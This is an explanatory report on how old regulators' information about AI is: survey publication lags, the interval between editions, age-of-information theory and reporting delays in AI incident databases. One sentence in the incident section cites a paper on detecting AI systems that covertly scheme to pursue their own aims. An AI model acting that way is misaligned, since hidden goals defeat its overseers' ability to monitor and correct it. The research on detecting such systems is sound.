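# How old supervisors' information about AI is, and how it could be kept current

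## What is a supervisory snapshot, and how is its age measured?

A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether firms already in business follow the rules and manage their risks. It asks them for data, reads their documents, talks to their staff and can order changes when it finds a problem. In finance, prudential supervisors monitor whether banks and insurers stay solvent, while conduct supervisors monitor how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Medicines agencies and aviation authorities do similar work in their fields.

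Supervisors cannot directly watch the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that firms run inside their own operations, so they rely on descriptions that somebody compiles. Each description covers a date that has already passed by the time the supervisor reads it. A *supervisory snapshot* is a description, made or received by an overseer, of AI use, harm or capacity at one date. Its age matters because AI changes within months, while a supervisor may use the same snapshot for a year or more.

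Snapshots of AI come mainly from thematic reviews, incident databases and compute reporting. In a thematic review, a supervisor studies one subject across many firms at once, using questionnaires, documents or interviews. The UK's conduct supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regularly publishes what it learns from such work. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) sets out good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, questioned its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms.

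An incident database records events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one called the AI Incidents Monitor, which the Financial Stability Board lists as a public source on AI-related cyber incidents. Compute reporting means telling an authority about large training runs or large clusters of AI chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, its *training compute*, gives a rough early indication of how capable the model may be.

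### The dates in the life of a snapshot

Suppose a supervisor asks banks which AI systems they were running on 31 March 2026. That day is the *reference date*, the date or period that the data describe. The banks must answer by 30 April, the close of collection. The supervisor follows up on missing replies, checks the answers, writes a commentary and publishes the findings on 30 June. They stay in use until the next edition appears in June 2028.

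If a questionnaire names no reference date, firms describe whatever they are running when they fill it in, and the survey's closing date is the best available substitute. Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that firms had until 31 July 2026 to answer the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). An age counted from a closing date is slightly too low, because some firms will have answered earlier. The understatement is larger when a question covers a whole period. If a supervisor asks about incidents over the past twelve months, the age is conventionally counted from the last day of those twelve months, although a typical incident in the answers happened about six months before that.

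Three durations follow from these dates:

- *Publication lag* is the time from the reference date to publication of the findings. In the example it is three months.
- The *interval between editions* is the time from one publication to the next in the same series, here two years.
- *Age in use* is how old the newest available data are on the day someone relies on them.

A publisher can state the lag and the interval once, but age in use depends on when the reader opens the document. The Financial Stability Board, for example, fielded its survey in early 2025 and published the results that October, so anyone who relies on them in December 2026 is using answers more than a year and a half old.

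A snapshot's age also depends on who is reading it. Staff inside the authority can see firms' answers as soon as they arrive, so the information is newer when they first read it. Legislators, researchers and other authorities usually have to wait for publication, which may never happen. The Financial Stability Board found that only just over half of the supervisors that collect data on AI publish aggregate findings.

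### Timeliness in official statistics

Government statisticians have kept these durations separate for decades. In 1996 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) set up a voluntary standard for countries that publish economic data. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), which contains the standard and its later amendments, distinguishes *periodicity*, how often a country compiles the data, from *timeliness*, the time between the reference date and the data's release (the publication lag). The standard sets a limit for each. Subscribing countries compile consumer prices monthly and release them within a month, and they compile gross domestic product (GDP) quarterly and release it within a quarter.

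Under *ESS Quality and performance Indicators 2014* (2014), from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, a statistical office counts the days, weeks or months from the last day of the reference period to the date of release. It does this separately for first and final results, since an office can often release preliminary figures well before it finishes checking. A supervisor with a slow review could likewise calculate separate ages for its preliminary and final findings.

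Eurostat separates both from *punctuality*, the difference between the promised release date and the actual one. A supervisor that publishes a review on the day it announced is punctual, even if the data are a year old. Some of the lag has little to do with data. Eurostat's *Glossary:Timeliness* (2021) mentions the time offices spend preparing commentary and printing.

These standards do not give a single figure for how old the data are when people use them. Calculating one requires combining the lag and the interval.

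### How age in use rises and falls

If the publication lag *L* and the interval between editions *T* are constant, the newest available data are *L* old on the day an edition is published and *L + T* old just before the next one, which brings the age back down to *L*. Because the age rises at a constant rate between editions, its average is halfway between these values, at *L + T/2*.

For the two-yearly survey with a three-month lag, *L* is 3 months and *T* is 24 months. The data are 3 months old at publication, 15 months old on average and 27 months old at worst. They become a year old nine months after publication and stay in use for another 15 months, so the newest available data are more than a year old for 15 months out of every 24.

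The average is calculated as if people consulted the survey equally often throughout the cycle. If most of them read it in the first few weeks, the information will typically be newer than that when they use it. An official who plans next year's inspections shortly before a new edition comes out uses information that is close to its maximum age.

Halving the interval would give the supervisor fresher information than halving the lag. Cutting the lag to six weeks would reduce the average age from 15 months to 13.5, while making the survey annual would reduce it to 9. Even if the two-yearly survey were published instantly, the average age would be 12 months. The table compares these cases with two of the IMF's limits, in months.

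| Series | Interval | Lag | Age at publication | Average age | Age at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, IMF limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| GDP, IMF limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| AI survey every two years | 24 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| Same survey, published at once | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Same survey, every year | 12 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Every year, with double the lag | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

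The GDP figures and the two-yearly survey have the same lag, so they would rate equally on timeliness alone. But the survey data are on average more than three times as old while in use, which is a good reason to follow Eurostat's suggestion to compare lags among statistics with the same periodicity.

Cutting a month from the lag *L* lowers the average age by a full month, while cutting a month from the interval *T* lowers it by half a month. The interval contributes more to the average age when *T/2* is greater than *L*, as in the survey example, where the interval is very long. The lag contributes more when *T/2* is smaller than *L*. An incident database that adds new records every day has an interval close to zero, so almost all of the age of its contents comes from the time each report takes to arrive. The supervisor would need faster reports in that case, because more frequent updates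 would hardly help.

When surveys are irregular, the data are older on average than the simple formula suggests. Suppose a supervisor still averages one survey every two years but alternates gaps of one year and three. With the same three-month lag, the average age rises from 15 months to 18 and the worst case from 27 to 39. The data grow older during the long gaps, and a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap because it covers more of the calendar. This matters for AI because financial authorities mostly run their AI surveys ad hoc, as the Financial Stability Board reported.

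### The same measure in communications theory

Engineers reached the same calculation by studying systems in which cars broadcast their positions to nearby cars. The receiving cars need recent positions, but a wireless channel can carry only so many messages. In *Real-time status*, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) asked how often a source in such a system should send updates, and judged the answer by the average age of the receiver's information. Researchers now call this measure *age of information*. At any moment it equals the current time minus the time stamp on the freshest update received, which is the same as age in use.

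*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the work that followed and gives a general formula for the average age. With a constant lag, the formula reduces to *L* plus the average of the squared intervals divided by twice the average interval. This equals *L + T/2* when the intervals are all equal, and gives the higher figure for the irregular survey above because its intervals vary. The worst case is called *peak age*, which *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) treats as a separate measure from the average. A supervisor has reason to care about both, since data with a tolerable average age can still be very old for a long stretch before each new edition.

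The main finding of Kaul and colleagues was that the ideal update rate for keeping information fresh differs both from the rate that gets the most messages through and from the rate that delivers each message fastest. If a source sends constantly, its messages queue and are old when they arrive. If it sends rarely, each message travels without waiting, but the receiver hears nothing for long periods. In the simplest model, where updates arrive at random and take a random time to process, Yates and colleagues report that age is lowest when the processor is idle about 47 percent of the time. That percentage should not be applied to a supervisor, which can choose its survey dates instead of accepting them at random, but the same reasoning applies. An authority that publishes a rare survey quickly has minimised delay, but its information still ages until the next survey.

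A closer fit is a source that starts a new update as soon as it has delivered the last one. If a single team needs three months to take a survey from reference date to publication and then immediately begins again, lag and interval are both three months, so the average age is 4.5 months, or one and a half times the processing time. Yates and colleagues show that no system handling one update at a time can achieve a lower multiple. In the two-yearly survey the average age was 15 months. The other 10.5 months come entirely from the pauses between surveys, which a supervisor may have good reasons to keep. Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, weigh the poor decisions that come from stale information against the cost of updating it.

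The theory also assumes that the newest update makes earlier ones obsolete. This is roughly true of a survey of AI adoption, where this year's percentage replaces last year's, but much less true of incident reports. A report of a harm in January is still worth reading after a June report arrives, and a supervisor that discarded its backlog to keep the average age of its reports down would lose the cases it was trying to count.

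### When old data become outdated data

A snapshot's age measures only how much time has passed. Whether a twelve-month-old snapshot is still accurate depends on how much its subject has changed, so Yates and colleagues also describe penalty functions that convert age into a loss. The error from using an old reading grows and then levels off in a stable system, but grows exponentially with age in an unstable one.

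Traditional statistical practice accepts delays on the assumption that the data change slowly. A paper on official statistics published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2000) ranks timeliness low for structural data, the figures that describe how an economy is put together. It argues that such data change slowly, so a delay of several months is acceptable, and that analysts need time to get the full value out of them. A survey of which firms use AI, and for what, resembles structural data in form. Whether a similar delay is acceptable depends on how fast AI use is changing, because faster change means larger errors between editions.

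The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report lists timeliness among the considerations for authorities designing AI data collection, alongside relevance, representative coverage, common definitions and the burden on firms. Because AI is developing rapidly, the Board recommended collecting data at regular intervals, warning that "snapshots could quickly become outdated". It did not specify how quickly, or set a maximum age. Its advice does address the interval between collections, which accounts for most of the age of the data in a two-yearly survey. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the Board collected data annually, and none did so more often. Even with instant publication, those collecting annually would have had data that was six months old on average. Most respondents planned to expand their data collection, so the count of annual collections may now be out of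 date.

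## How old are reviews and surveys of AI when they are published?

Between October 2024 and October 2026, financial authorities, a UK government department and a university published seven studies whose dates show how old their information about AI was when it first became public. Its age ranged from just under three months to ten months. Six of the studies concern finance, and the other covers businesses across the UK economy. The seven may not be typical, because outsiders cannot measure the age of information in reviews that authorities do not publish.

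### Seven dated cases

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises how financial firms treat consumers, took the longest to publish its review. *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 AI uses that 23 licensed firms were running or developing as at December 2023. ASIC staff met 12 of the firms in June 2024, and ASIC published the review on 29 October 2024, ten months after the end of December 2023.

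The Bank of England and the FCA needed less than a third of that time for the fourth edition of their joint survey of UK financial firms. The survey closed on 31 July 2026, and they published the results 87 days later, on 26 October. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem noted. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence.

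The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, worked about as fast with a larger and more scattered set of respondents. It collected answers for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from October 2025 to January 2026 and published the report on 28 April. The answers came from 628 organisations: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities.

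Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) surveyed firms in February 2025 and published its findings on 27 June, about four months later. The groups listed in its *Thematic review of the use of AI in the financial sector* (2025) total 83 entities, including 22 insurers and 30 banks or branches of foreign banks. The authority chose them according to risk and wanted their answers partly to prepare for its new duties under the European Union's AI Act, so its staff had a use for the answers before publication.

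The example from outside finance is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Researchers then interviewed 50 of those businesses at greater length. The study's web page, *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), gives the publication date as 29 October, just over six months after the last telephone interview.

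The FCA also ran an open call for views to inform its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), known as the Mills Review. The call ran from 27 January to 24 February 2026, and the review appeared on 6 July. The four-month lag matters less than it would in a survey of current use, because the FCA asked how AI might reshape the sector by 2030 and beyond.

The remaining case is the Financial Stability Board's survey of its own members. The Board did not give an exact closing date, so the lag before publication could be from about six to nine months.

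| Study | Period of the data | Published | Lag in months | Interval since previous edition | Who answered | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | December 2023 | 29 October 2024 | 10 | First review | 23 firms, with 624 AI uses | Not stated |
| FIN-FSA | February 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 4 | – | 83 entities | Not stated |
| Financial Stability Board | Early 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 6 to 9 | – | 28 authorities | No legal duty |
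| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 3 | About 6 years | 628 organisations | No |
| FCA, Mills Review | 27 January to 24 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 4 | – | Open call for views | No |
| Bank of England and FCA | Closed 31 July 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 3 | 23 months | 196 firms, 105 in full | No |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | 7 January to 21 April 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 6 | About a year between waves | 3,503 businesses | No |

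A dash means that the publisher did not present the study as part of a series.

These lags start from the last day of collection, or from the end of the month if the publisher named only a month, so most answers were older than the lag shown. The UK department's interviews took 15 weeks, so at publication the earliest answers were nearly ten months old and those from the middle of the period were eight months old. Cambridge's earliest answers could have been almost seven months old, more than twice the lag in the table. Publishers could show how old the answers are by stating how many arrived in each month.

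A long lag also means that much of the period a forecast covers has passed before the forecast is published. ASIC found that 61% of the firms in its review planned to increase their use of AI over the next 12 months. About ten of those months had passed when it published the figure, and some of the firms had presumably already increased their use. In the UK financial survey, 14% of the firms that completed the full version planned to introduce AI agents within 12 months, but roughly nine of those months remained when the forecast was published.

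The interval between editions adds much more to the age of the UK financial data than the publication lag does. The Bank of England published the third edition on 21 November 2024, 23 months before the fourth. Just before the fourth came out, the newest published answers were more than 23 months old. If the Bank and the FCA keep to a two-year cycle and the same lag, the 2026 answers will be almost 27 months old when the next edition replaces them.

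### Where the months go

Cambridge published three months after it finished collecting answers from 628 organisations, while ASIC needed ten months for 23 firms, so the number of respondents does not explain the differences in lag. What the publishers asked for probably matters more. Cambridge and the UK financial authorities relied on questionnaires. ASIC also requested and read documents on each firm's AI strategy, policies and risk management, then questioned some firms in person.

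Even counting the AI uses took some work. According to ASIC's method appendix, some firms listed one use per line, while some larger firms put several on a single line. Some gave the date they last updated a model instead of the date they first deployed it. Others did not name the technique behind a model because they considered it commercially sensitive or their supplier had not told them. ASIC handled much of this with set rules. It counted each line as one use unless the firm had confirmed another number, and it used the earlier date when there were two. For firms with many AI uses, it examined only a selection in detail.

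About six of ASIC's ten months passed between the reference date and the end of the June meetings, and the other four between the meetings and publication. Analysis, drafting, design and official clearance all had to fit into those four months. The appendix gives no dates within them, so an outsider cannot tell which step took longest or whether quicker clearance would have made much difference.

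The UK department's technical annex covers more stages. Researchers first tested whether people understood the questions as intended (cognitive testing), then ran a pilot. After the main interviews, they weighted the results so that each type of business counted in proportion to its real numbers. The follow-up interviews and seven case studies added more work. Partly because of these steps, the department can describe UK businesses in general, which ASIC could not do for Australian finance.

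Testing and piloting happen before collection starts, so they do not add to the publication lag. But they make the questions older, and a questionnaire cannot cover a kind of AI that became important after it was designed. Long intervals between surveys have the same effect. Tech Monitor reported that the 2024 edition of the UK financial survey was the first to include questions on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. That edition appeared almost two years after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. The authorities could not have learned from earlier editions how many firms were using generative AI, however recent the answers were.

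Officials may be able to use a survey's findings before the public can see them. The UK government published plans for AI adoption in particular sectors in June and July 2026, after the department had finished its telephone interviews but months before it released the results. Officials could have consulted early findings when they wrote those plans, but businesses and members of Parliament who wanted to judge the plans against the survey had to wait until the end of October.

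The commentary in a report can also be newer than its data. Cambridge's April 2026 report mentions "recent" disclosures by the AI company Anthropic about its Mythos model, next to answers that respondents gave between October and January. A reader could easily assume that the percentages are as recent as the text around them. The Centre sometimes states which date a finding applies to. For example, when it ranks the companies whose models financial firms use most, it specifies that the ranking applies at the time of the survey.

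ASIC's slower method produced evidence that a short questionnaire would probably have missed. Its staff obtained a firm's internal report on a model that predicted which customers would fail to repay credit. The report, written about ten months after the firm started using the model, described it as a black box whose scores nobody could explain. The firm kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model. A questionnaire might have recorded only that the firm used AI in credit decisions.

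A longer delay may also be acceptable when the subject is how firms govern AI. ASIC argued that governance and risk management change slowly, which would make findings about them last longer than a count of AI uses. But of the 14 firms that planned to expand their use of AI, 13 were also planning or carrying out improvements to AI governance, so some of the policies that ASIC read may have been out of date by October. An authority could release the basic counts first, as statistical offices do with preliminary figures, and the governance findings when they are ready.

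### Who answers

Even a recent survey can mislead a supervisor if the firms that answered differ from those the supervisor oversees. ASIC selected the firms it thought most likely to be using AI and warned that they did not represent their sectors. Even so, 11 of the 23 firms reported fewer than six AI uses, and two of those reported none. ASIC also left out back-office functions and trading, so the 624 uses it counted are not a complete list for these firms.

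Voluntary surveys have a different problem, which is that firms choose whether to answer. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board that this self-selection biases their results, and a small majority of the surveys they described were voluntary. The direction of the bias is hard to know in advance, though firms that are proud of their AI projects may be more likely to answer than firms with little to report. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to simple questions and a form that firms with little to report could complete easily.

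The UK financial survey shows how much the result can depend on who answered which questions. DIGIT reported that 84 of the 105 firms that completed the full version (80%) had deployed AI agents. The other 91 respondents did not complete that version. The share among all 196 could be anywhere from 43%, if none of those 91 had agents, to 89%, if all of them did, and publishing the survey a month earlier would not have narrowed that range.

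Changes in the sample also make editions harder to compare. The survey had 118 respondents in 2024, according to Tech Monitor, and 196 in 2026. The Bank and the FCA cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison, and described their results as evidence about the participating firms. Part of any apparent change over the two years may therefore come from a different mix of firms. A supervisor could separate this from changes within firms by comparing only the firms that answered both times.

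Answering was not clearly compulsory in any of the studies in the table, so they cannot show whether a legal duty to answer would shorten the lag. Such a duty might save time on reminders, and it would reduce self-selection. But the UK financial survey was voluntary and still had one of the shortest lags, so a supervisor can publish within three months without making answers compulsory.

### How often authorities collect data

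The Financial Stability Board's survey is the best source on how often financial authorities collect data on AI. Its respondents came from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and most had supervisory duties. Fewer than half collected data annually, and none did so more often. Elsewhere in its report, the Board says that some authorities have "annual or biannual" reporting, which conflicts with the survey result if "biannual" means twice a year. The Board may well have meant every two years, which is how often the UK authorities run their survey.

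Regular reporting requirements were less common than surveys. Just over a third of the respondents with supervisory authority required firms to report regularly on AI. The others relied on surveys, public information or discussions with firms. Authorities said data collection was difficult because of the cost to themselves and to firms, their limited staff, and the need for follow-up conversations to understand the answers.

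Unsettled definitions were another difficulty. For example, some firms that buy a model and modify it report it as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If an authority improves the wording of such a question, it gets better answers, but they are harder to compare with those from the previous edition. Several respondents wanted international bodies to help develop common definitions. Members also recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, which would reduce the work for firms and make regular collection more feasible.

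The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed a wider group of authorities and found that only 24% collected data on AI adoption, and that 43% had no plan to start within two years. If all 130 authorities answered the question, about 31 were collecting data. By contrast, a large majority of the Financial Stability Board's respondents already collected such data, even though the Board had asked them months earlier.

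The results probably differ because the two surveys reached different authorities, as authorities are unlikely to have abandoned data collection on that scale in less than a year. The Board surveyed its members, who come from a limited number of jurisdictions, while Cambridge's respondents of all kinds came from 151. The questions may also have differed in what they counted as collecting data. The Board's figures are therefore a poor guide to what supervisors do worldwide.

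An authority that collects no data of its own has to rely on information from elsewhere, so a shorter publication lag at home would not help it. A supervisor that relies on Cambridge's survey gets answers that were already three months old at publication, and most of them describe firms it does not oversee. Some public sources are much more frequent, such as the US Census Bureau's business survey, which comes out every two weeks, but they cover fewer of the details a supervisor needs.

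### Parliament's criticism and the regulators' reply

At a UK parliamentary hearing on 15 October 2025, the Bank of England's Tom Mutton relied on an old survey to describe how financial firms use AI (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Citing the Bank's joint survey with the FCA, he said that roughly 70% of uses were of low importance to the firm and that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models they used. He spoke in the present tense and did not mention the survey's date. The newest edition at the time had been published almost 11 months earlier, and firms had answered it before then.

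The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the regulators were alert to what might go wrong or were waiting for it to happen. David Geale of the FCA answered that supervisors can use complaints, financial ombudsman cases and trends in product sales to check whether customers are getting the outcomes a firm intended. He would not expect supervisors to examine individual AI models. His colleague Jessica Rusu pointed to the FCA's testing programmes, where its staff see how firms are building AI systems before the firms release them.

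In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes the committee's view that they were "not doing enough" to manage the risks. The committee mainly asked for action, including stress tests built around AI and tighter oversight of the large AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. But the age of the evidence is also relevant to this complaint, because an authority that waits for evidence will act later if the evidence is slow to arrive.

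Parliament published the replies of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and presented the two-yearly survey as one of several sources. The Bank and the FCA had set up an AI Consortium in May 2025, where they discuss AI with firms and other experts. Supervisors had made AI a priority for their 2026 meetings with firms, and the Bank's market specialists also spoke to companies it does not regulate. The FCA similarly cited extensive engagement with industry over the previous 12 months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

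Such contact gives officials newer information than a survey every two years. The part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers discussed AI with chief risk officers in October 2025 and published an account in November. The Bank held three more roundtables late that year, for different types of bank and for insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. In April 2026 its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The latest published survey had come out more than 16 months earlier, so the committee presumably also relied on newer evidence.

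Meetings are less useful for finding out how common something is. The Bank invited chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises, and their experience may differ from that of smaller firms. The Financial Stability Board noted that firms may hold back details in public settings, and that outreach takes a lot of time and is hard to repeat in the same form. Outreach can also be slow to produce a report. The Bank and the FCA launched an earlier forum on AI in 2020, held quarterly meetings and workshops, and published the final report in February 2022.

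Breeden herself called the survey's insight "crucial", and Mutton used the survey when he needed figures. The regulators' reply is therefore convincing about what their staff could learn between editions, but much less convincing about what anyone else could check. According to Computer Weekly, Hillier conceded only that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". A member of her committee who wanted the survey's latest percentages that April would still have had to use the 2024 edition and wait until 26 October for newer ones.

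## How long do AI incidents take to reach a database, a regulator and the public?

The answers to a survey all date from about the same time, but each record in an incident database has its own delay. Suppose a lender's AI system starts wrongly rejecting applicants on 1 March. The lender's staff notice on 1 June, and a newspaper reports the problem on 1 July. A reader submits the article to a database on 10 July, and an editor adds the incident on 20 July. The *reporting delay*, the time from an event until it is entered in a database or reported to a regulator, is 141 days. If the database publishes its yearly totals the following April, the incident first appears in them more than a year after it began.

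Of those 141 days, the lender took 92 to notice the problem and the newspaper took another 30, so a quicker editor could save at most ten. A supervisor therefore needs to know which stage is slow before trying to speed up reports. Researchers have measured only some of the stages.

### How soon the press reports an incident

The best measurements come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that it relies on the press because AI had no reporting requirement like the one in US law for aviation accidents and incidents. The founders therefore collected cases that had received popular or academic coverage.

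*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of incidents in the database with the dates of the reports about them. For 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, the mean delay was 170 days. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, the median delay after 2021 was one day.

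These two figures exaggerate the difference, because a few very late reports can greatly raise a mean without affecting a median. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of about 17 days. They also seem to have calculated a delay for every report, including later reports about incidents that were already public. If so, an article about a court case two years after a crash would raise the mean, even if the crash was first reported the next morning.

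Some deepfake reports were late too. When the researchers adjusted recent months for missing reports, they chose a period long enough to cover 95% of past delays, which was four months for deepfakes and six for vehicles. A supervisor who looked at last month's deepfake incidents would therefore probably see most of them, but would have to wait several months for a nearly complete count.

The measured delay also depends on how editors date an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's current rules. Editors use the date of the event if they know it, then the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and the article's publication date only as a last resort. When they use the publication date, the measured delay is zero, even if the event happened months earlier. If editors followed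 a similar rule for the deepfake incidents, some of the delays measured as one day may have been longer.

Some incidents have no single date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date because they can continue for months and change during that time.

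There is no comparable measurement of the next stage, from a published article to a database entry. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a chart called "Reporting Lag", but that chart also stops when the first report is published. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, puts the time to reach a database at "days, weeks, or even months" without giving a distribution. Researchers could calculate one from the AI Incident Database's downloadable data, which include when people submitted each report.

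### Editors, automated collection and classification by AI

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event in which AI played a meaningful part in causing harm or nearly causing it. If the database already has a record of the event, the editor attaches the article to that record. Otherwise the editor creates a new one, with a date, a short description and the names of the organisations involved.

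Very few people do the work of recording AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors have the next largest total, 156. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents. If one of these people were away for a month, fewer new incidents could be recorded even if AI was causing just as much harm.

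The editors seem to have roughly kept up with submissions in 2025. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents in the data they downloaded on 10 March, and Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 on 13 October. The database therefore grew by about 33 incidents a month, close to the monthly average of 30 that it later recorded for the year. But some of the additions were older incidents, so there may still have been a backlog.

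The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), it takes groups of articles about the same AI-related event from a news intelligence platform. It labels events that caused harm as incidents and those that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. Users can view either or both.

The OECD counts more than ten times as many AI incidents as the AI Incident Database. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), puts the OECD's average at 326 a month for the six months to January 2026. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025. Stanford HAI judges that human editors produce better records but add them more slowly, and that their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.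 The OECD's software searches in many languages.

Automated collection also seems to fill in recent months quickly. January 2026 had the highest total in the OECD series, 435, although the search behind Stanford HAI's chart covered dates only up to 2 February. If Stanford HAI ran the search at about that time, the software had found all those incidents within days of the end of the month. However, January may have had unusually many incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) described a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok model after an update in late December.

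Software that collects news can record an incident only after somebody publishes a report of it. In the lender example, the OECD's monitor could have recorded the incident on 1 July instead of 20 July, which would have cut the delay from 141 days to 122. It could not have recorded the incident during the previous four months, when the rejections were happening but no newspaper knew about them.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, so that users can search for patterns. It can process a large backlog quickly, but it receives incidents only after that database does and misses any that the database misses. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but still advises users to treat trends as indicative and to check them by other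 means.

### What press coverage leaves out

All three sources depend on public information, so faster processing would not reveal incidents that companies keep to themselves. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are best placed to record AI failures but have a legal reason not to, because people who sue them could obtain the records. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped companies and governments would share such data with it, but after eight years few had.

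California's records of self-driving car collisions give some idea of how much the press misses. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report a collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month and none in more than half the months, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

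The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Shifting the database's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant, so delay explains little of the difference. The database also includes vehicle incidents from outside California and cases involving driver assistance, but these seem unlikely to explain such a weak relationship.

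Press attention can rise while crashes fall. After the self-driving taxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the California data fell to almost zero, but the AI Incident Database's figures rose slightly because journalists were writing about the suspension. A regulator with only the press-based figures might have concluded that the danger was growing.

### Why the newest counts are too low

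When people count incidents by the date they happened, the newest months are incomplete because some reports have not arrived yet. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. Suppose 40 incidents happen every month. Half are in the database by the end of the same month, 75% a month later, 90% after two months and all of them after three. On 31 December the database would contain:

| Month of incident | Incidents that happened | In the database on 31 December |
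|---|---|---|
| September | 40 | 40 |
| October | 40 | 36 |
| November | 40 | 30 |
| December | 40 | 20 |

A chart of the last column would show incidents halving since September, although the actual number had not changed. Late reports can also hide an increase. If 80 incidents had happened in December, the database would contain only 40 of them, the same number as for September, and a supervisor would miss the doubling until the remaining reports arrived.

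Counting incidents by the date editors added them avoids this shortfall, because late reports don't change the number of records added in a past month. But that count mixes new incidents with old ones, and it rises whenever editors work through a backlog. The AI Incident Database's regular roundups cover newly added records, so a longer roundup doesn't necessarily mean that AI caused more harm in that period.

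Delays can also distort comparisons between kinds of harm, because some take longer to come to light than others. Booth reported, from an AI-assisted classification of the database, that incidents of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation had decreased in 2025, while scams and harmful interactions with chatbots had increased. Part of the decrease in discrimination could be due to delay. A deepfake scam is often visible as soon as it circulates, but a biased algorithm may come to light only through a lawsuit or a long investigation. The most recent year would then be missing more discrimination cases than earlier years, for which there has been more time to report them.

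Researchers could test this by using saved copies of the database to compare the 2025 incidents recorded by January 2026 with the 2024 incidents recorded by January 2025, so that reports for both years have had the same time to arrive. Statisticians can also estimate how many reports are still missing if they know how long earlier reports took to arrive.

### How yearly totals change

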